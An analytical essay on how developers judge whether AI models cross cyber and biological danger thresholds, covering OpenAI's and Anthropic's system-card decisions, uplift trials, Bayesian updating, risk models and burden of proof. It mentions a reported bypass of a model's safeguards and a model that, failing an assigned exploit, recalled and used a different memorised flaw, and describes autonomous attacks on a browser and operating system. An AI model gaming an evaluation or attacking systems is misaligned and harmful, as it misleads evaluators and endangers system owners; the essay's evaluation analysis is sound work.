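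Counts of exploited flaws are a closer measure of harm than counts of recorded flaws. The share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4% even as the total grew, according to VulnCheck figures that Clubic published in November 2026. It is reassuring that most newly found flaws have not led to attacks, but the number exploited still rises with the total. At 1.4%, it would be about 670 of the flaws recorded in 2025 and about 1,480 of those recorded from January to November 2026.

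The US government's catalogue of exploited flaws suggests slower growth. Stevenson counted 246 additions in 2026 by 30 September, against 245 in all of 2025, a pace about a third faster. The government uses its own criteria and also adds flaws recorded in earlier years, so the two growth figures need not match. Both suggest that attackers exploited more flaws in 2026 than in 2025.

The 1.4% may also rise as attackers get to the newest flaws. The Next Web gives a median of 80 days from a flaw's publication to its known exploitation in the first half of 2026, down from 120 days in 2025. About a third of the flaws recorded in 2026 appeared in October and November, so none of those had been public for 80 days by early December. A fairer comparison would follow each month's flaws for the same length of time, such as six months, and count the flaws that attackers exploited in that period.

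### Why a lack of harm is weak evidence of inability

The polls found no increase in harm during a year when models became much better at attacking computers. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) summarises an analysis that found a big jump in Mythos's ability to exploit flaws. A model can therefore gain a dangerous ability without any visible effect on the public.

A lack of harm after release may mean that safeguards are working. Anthropic relied on safeguards rather than reduced capabilities when it released Claude Fable 5 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic splits Claude Fable 5 amid cyber risk fears*). If attackers got little from Fable 5 because it refused to help them, the lack of harm is evidence about the safeguards. It would not be reassuring about stolen weights or an equally capable open-weight model.

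The polls from June and September are a poor test of how Fable 5 would affect crime rates, because hardly anyone could use the model for part of the summer. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that Anthropic released it on 9 June and suspended access for all users after a US government directive on 12 June. The government reportedly acted because Amazon had found a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic later restored access.

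If few people want to cause a harm, a year without a successful attack is only weak evidence that a model doesn't help attackers. Suppose five people a year attempt a certain kind of attack, and each has a 1% chance of success without a model. If a model raised that chance to 10%, there would still be a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of a year with no successful attack, compared with 95% (0.99⁵) if the model made no difference. Someone who considered these two possibilities equally likely at the start of the year should still put the chance that the model helps at about 38% after a year with no successful attack.

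A year without a rise in harm is much better evidence about a model's ability to help with common crimes, such as fraud, than with rare ones, such as biological attacks. Criminals attempt fraud so often that a tenfold increase in their success rate would soon show up in surveys and bank losses. Even so, safeguards or better defences could explain why fraud did not surge.

Harm may also come later, because criminals need time to learn what a new model can do and build tools around it. Victims may then take months to notice and report an attack. In a November 2026 speech quoted by Whitehouse, the head of the NCSC warned that the coming months could bring an unprecedented rise in cyber incidents. This forecast is not evidence that models have already caused such a rise.

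Sulmeyer (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that publicly known cyber operations have rarely had strategic effects mainly because human experts are in short supply. He expects AI to ease that shortage. If he is right, the modest results of past operations are a poor guide to what attackers will achieve with capable agents.

A longer record would be more informative. In the example with five attempts a year, the probability of ten years without a successful attack would be about 0.5% if the model raised the chance of success to 10%, and about 61% if it made no difference. But developers replace their models within months, so that record would mostly be evidence about models that attackers had stopped using.

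## Combining the evidence into a judgement

Developers have to choose a model's safeguards before release, when nobody can measure the harm it will cause. At that point they have test scores, small trials and experts' opinions, which often disagree. Large developers have therefore published thresholds, which are levels of capability at which they promise stronger safeguards. They state in their system cards which thresholds they think a model has reached.

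### Turning a threshold into scores

A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. No test measures this directly, so OpenAI starts from a hypothesis about what holds novices back. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists laboratory skill, especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, as one of the main obstacles. So OpenAI gives the model four written tests of those skills and compares each score with a mark derived from experts' results.

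| Test | OpenAI's mark | GPT-6 Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, open-answer version | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The last column counts refusals as correct, so it is an upper limit, since the model would probably have got some of those questions wrong. Astra passed three of the four marks when refusals were counted this way, but only two on its raw scores. As a precaution, OpenAI treated the model as High, and said that laboratory uplift studies might change that rating. OpenAI uses the same biology tests to rate chemistry.

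How informative the scores are depends on how sound the hypothesis behind them is. Active Site's trial gives some reason to doubt that hypothesis, because beginners gained little from models that already did very well on virology questions. But the trial used models from 2025 and could not rule out a moderate benefit, so the precaution seems reasonable.

### Anthropic's decision on Claude Mythos 5.2

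Each of Anthropic's two threat models for chemical and biological weapons has its own threshold, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for new ones. Anthropic already treated Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, as having reached CB-1. In November it decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the main results from the system card. People worked with the model for up to 16 hours on one of two scenarios, about bacteriophages or rare-earth elements, and graders assessed their reports. Some results suggested that the model was very useful:

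- Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5.
- Of the 32 participants, 27 thought they could not have finished in time without it.

No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model also overestimated how new its ideas were and cited literature that was only loosely relevant. Anthropic concluded that the model was highly capable at literature review and computational analysis but poor at judging novelty and which technical details mattered.

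The low feasibility scores and poor judgement seem to have been decisive. Anthropic had reasoned the same way about Opus 5.5, which still had several weaknesses that it had considered disqualifying for CB-2 in an earlier model. This reasoning makes sense because a specialist's main contribution to a new project is knowing which ideas are worth pursuing, and a model that only speeds up the reading does not replace the specialist.

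The evidence is still fairly thin. Graders judged feasibility by reading reports. Participants believed they needed the model, but METR's programmers were wrong in a similar self-assessment. Teams also had significant trouble with the software around the model, so better software might have raised the scores without any change to the model.

Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews most major system cards, agrees that the model is below CB-2 but wants Anthropic to explain what score would have put it above. Comparing decisions over time is also difficult because Anthropic changed the threshold. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on the updated threshold for new biological and chemical weapons.

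His larger worry is a sudden jump. Each model has been modestly better than the last, but he expects someone will eventually find a way around the remaining weaknesses. He is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance".

Suppose a plan for something new works only if ten separate judgements are all correct. A model that gets each one right 70% of the time would produce a workable plan about 3% of the time. At 80% the figure is 11%, at 90% it is 35%, and at 95% it is 60%. Several models in a row could therefore produce almost no workable plans, and the next could produce far more after an improvement no larger than the earlier ones.

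The jump might also come after release, if users found a way to compensate for the model's poor judgement. No test before release would detect that. Anthropic could reduce both risks by scoring each judgement separately as well as the whole plan, and by repeating the exercise on released models as users' methods improve.

### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI reached the opposite conclusion about GPT-6 Astra's ability to attack computers, rating it "Critical", the first model to receive that rating. A model qualifies if it meets either of two conditions:

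- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help.
- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI's Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws, but OpenAI suspected that the model remembered some of the flaws. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different one and used that. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company then built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor and also used two flaws that nobody had reported.

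Next, OpenAI's experts had Astra try to break into a widely used browser and an operating system. They supervised it for safety but could not offer ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that the copy it attacked lacked some of the protections in the public version. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the public version. It gained full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

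Irregular's results were less clear. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges on real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

These results can all be correct, because OpenAI gave the model web access and up to 64 helper agents, while Irregular tested it without public internet access. The failures in Irregular's tests do not cancel the successes in OpenAI's, because a fair success is stronger evidence than a failure. But two products are a small basis for concluding that a model can break into "many" systems, so the rating still involved a generous reading of the evidence. OpenAI chose caution, delaying parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, and at first limiting the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

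The successful attacks were the strongest evidence for OpenAI's decision, and anyone with the same software could check them by running them. Anthropic had no comparable evidence for a new biological weapon, because nobody could responsibly build one to test whether a plan works. OpenAI's cyber rating therefore has firmer support than either company's biology rating.

### One capability, several kinds of evidence

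A single rating for "cyber capability" can combine abilities for which the evidence differs greatly. When Epoch AI asked in June 2026 whether people had overhyped Claude Mythos Preview, it considered the ability to find a flaw separately from the ability to build an attack from a known one.

Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks into an index of how well models build attacks. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval, 3 to 13 months), while GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5). Some people saw no difference between the two models because they relied on results from an early version of Mythos Preview, or on tests where both models scored close to the maximum. Anthropic's tests on real software also showed a large improvement, so Epoch considered the advance clear.

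Every available benchmark for finding flaws was too easy to separate the leading models, so Epoch turned to records and companies' reports. In April, the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level, and in May it was 262% above. Palo Alto Networks, a security company with early access, reported that leading models had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks.

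But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview, so they may have found more flaws because they searched more. The startup AISLE reported that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Mythos Preview had by then found only one minor flaw in curl, which other AI tools had already searched thoroughly, and had raised four false alarms there.

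Epoch concluded that Mythos Preview was a large advance in building attacks, but that its advantage in finding flaws on a fixed budget was unclear. That advantage may be mostly that it raises fewer false alarms and judges severity better. One test would be to give an older model the same programs and budget, then compare how many confirmed flaws each model finds.

### How far one trial should change a judgement

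A verdict of "not crossed" does not show how confident the developer is or how much a new result should change that confidence. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, can help with the second.

Suppose there is a 20% chance, before a trial, that a model gives dangerous uplift. The trial has 30% power, so it would miss such uplift 70% of the time. It has a 5% false-positive rate, so it would find nothing 95% of the time if the model were harmless. If the trial finds no significant effect, the chance that the model is dangerous becomes

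(0.20 × 0.70) / (0.20 × 0.70 + 0.80 × 0.95) ≈ 16%.

| Power of the trial | Chance of danger after no significant effect | Chance of danger after a significant effect |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 16% | 60% |
| 90% | 3% | 82% |

If the weak trial finds nothing, the estimate barely changes. It would take about seven independent weak trials, all finding nothing, to lower the estimate as far as one strong trial does.

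A trial's power also depends on how much uplift counts as dangerous. Active Site's trial was about twice as likely to detect a tripling of the odds of success as a doubling. Its result would lower the chance of danger from the same 20% starting point to about 6% if a tripling counts as dangerous, but only to about 14% if a doubling does.

The same formula can combine different kinds of evidence, but only if we account for their overlap. Two written virology tests mostly measure the same knowledge, so a model that passes one will probably pass the other. Treating the second pass as independent evidence would exaggerate the danger.

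### Forecasts and risk models

The starting figure of 20% was invented. In practice, such figures often come from experts, whose record on this subject is mixed. Luca Righetti's essay for METR reports that the result of the Active Site trial surprised most specialists and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting competitions). They had expected models to help beginners more, and several lowered their estimates of risk somewhat afterwards. The trial's designers had also been too optimistic.

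Experts had made the opposite mistake about written tests. In a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, most experts thought that models would not match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 appears to have matched one that spring. Lowering every expert estimate to correct for the bench trial would therefore be wrong.

Asking more experts helps only a little if they all rely on the same information. Suppose each forecast is typically wrong by 10 percentage points. The average of 50 forecasts would typically be wrong by 1.4 points if the errors were independent, but by about 7.8 points if the errors had a correlation of 0.6. Forecasts are most useful when researchers record them before a trial, because everyone can then see how surprising the result was.

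A risk model uses expert estimates to turn test results into a probability of harm. In a very simple example from the 2025 survey, the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if models matched the top team on the virology test. The fivefold increase was the experts' opinion of what the score would mean in practice, which nobody had measured.

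More detailed risk models divide the route to harm into steps. Suppose five people a year attempt an attack, 10% of them obtain what they need, 2% of those succeed in the laboratory, and 10% of those cause mass casualties. The expected number of mass-casualty attacks is 5 × 0.10 × 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.001 a year, or one every thousand years. A language model that doubled the laboratory success rate would double the expected number of attacks.

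This approach shows people exactly where they disagree, but the errors multiply. If each of the four numbers could be off by a factor of three, and the errors are independent, the result could be off by a factor of about nine. If all the errors went in the same direction, it could be off by a factor of 81. The relative change is more reliable because it depends only on how much the model helps at one step. But that number is usually an expert's interpretation of a test score, so it is the most important one to check with a trial.

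Expert opinion also determines thresholds that look objective. OpenAI used four tests of predicting experimental results to assess whether Astra had reached the Critical level in biology, and the model fell short on all of them. On one, it scored 0.45 against a threshold of 0.75. OpenAI set three of the thresholds with the help of a survey of 14 outside experts and acknowledges that choosing them was difficult. A slightly different threshold would not have changed the result for Astra, but a future model may come much closer to the threshold.

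### Checking quick tests against regular trials

Righetti proposes running a bench trial about every six months, which would replace some of this guesswork with measurement. If people did better in the trials when using models that scored higher on a quick test, developers would have reason to rely on that test between trials.

Showing that test scores predict people's success would take time. Two trials a year with one model each would give four data points after two years, and the correlation would have to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant. Three models in each trial would give 12 points, and a correlation of 0.58 would be enough. Righetti notes that adding a model is straightforward once a team has recruited participants, but comparing models properly would require more people. AI companies could share the cost, or government safety institutes could run the trials.

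Anthropic introduced four versions of Mythos between April and November 2026, so a trial every six months would miss some releases. Righetti accepts missing them only where developers can largely reverse a release. His proposal does not cover long gaps between trials, or cases where even a few months of higher risk would be intolerable. Even with a closed model, tightening safeguards later only limits future harm, because the developer can't take back what a user has already learned.

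Outsiders can check a developer's judgement only if it publishes enough detail. McCaslin and colleagues, including Righetti, consulted 23 experts in developing STREAM, their reporting standard. It has six parts:

1. The threat model that the test is relevant to, and the results that would show a dangerous capability to be present or absent.
2. The number and type of questions, and how graders marked the answers.
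3. The version of the model, its safeguards and the elicitation.
4. The scores, with their uncertainty.
5. The human baseline, or a reason for not having one.
6. The conclusion, and what would have changed it.

Under the last part, developers should also predict how models will perform in the near future, state how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and describe any notable disagreements. If some details are too dangerous to publish, developers can show them to an independent organisation, which confirms them in a public statement.

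STREAM would require developers to answer Mowshowitz's question about what score would have crossed the threshold. But it covers the quality of reporting, so a developer could follow it perfectly and still use a poor test. It also offers only preliminary guidance on trials with people. The decision on Mythos 5.2 seems to have depended mostly on expert-graded reports, which need their own full standard.

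### Where should the burden of proof lie?

People can disagree about what to do with the same inconclusive evidence. Some think the developer should have to show that a model is safe. The developer knows most about the model, profits from the release and can pay for trials, while other people would suffer most of the harm. McCaslin and colleagues also point to industries that misled the public about safety, such as tobacco, and to the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx.

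Others think that critics should have to show that a model is dangerous. No trial can prove that a model will never help anyone cause harm, so a strict rule requiring proof of safety could block useful models indefinitely. Safeguards can also stop too much harmless work. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August for this reason, but continued to block dual-use work in areas such as virology and toxicology.

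Comparing the cost of safeguards with the harm they would prevent can settle some cases. Suppose safeguards would prevent 20 times as much harm as they cost if the model were dangerous, and none if it were harmless. They are then worth having whenever the chance that the model is dangerous is above 5%. In the worked example, a developer should keep them after the weak trial, which leaves a 16% chance of danger, but could remove them after the strong trial, which leaves a 3% chance.

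The burden of proof also affects which trials developers choose to run. If a model is presumed safe until someone proves otherwise, developers have little reason to pay for a large trial, because a small one is cheaper and unlikely to find evidence of danger. A small trial gains them almost nothing if they must prove the model safe. This is a strong argument for placing the burden on developers, as long as they know in advance what evidence would be enough.

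Decisions that are harder for the developer to undo should require more evidence. A developer can relax one safeguard on a closed model on moderate evidence, watch how people use the model and restore the safeguard if necessary. Publishing the weights of an equally capable model should require much stronger evidence.
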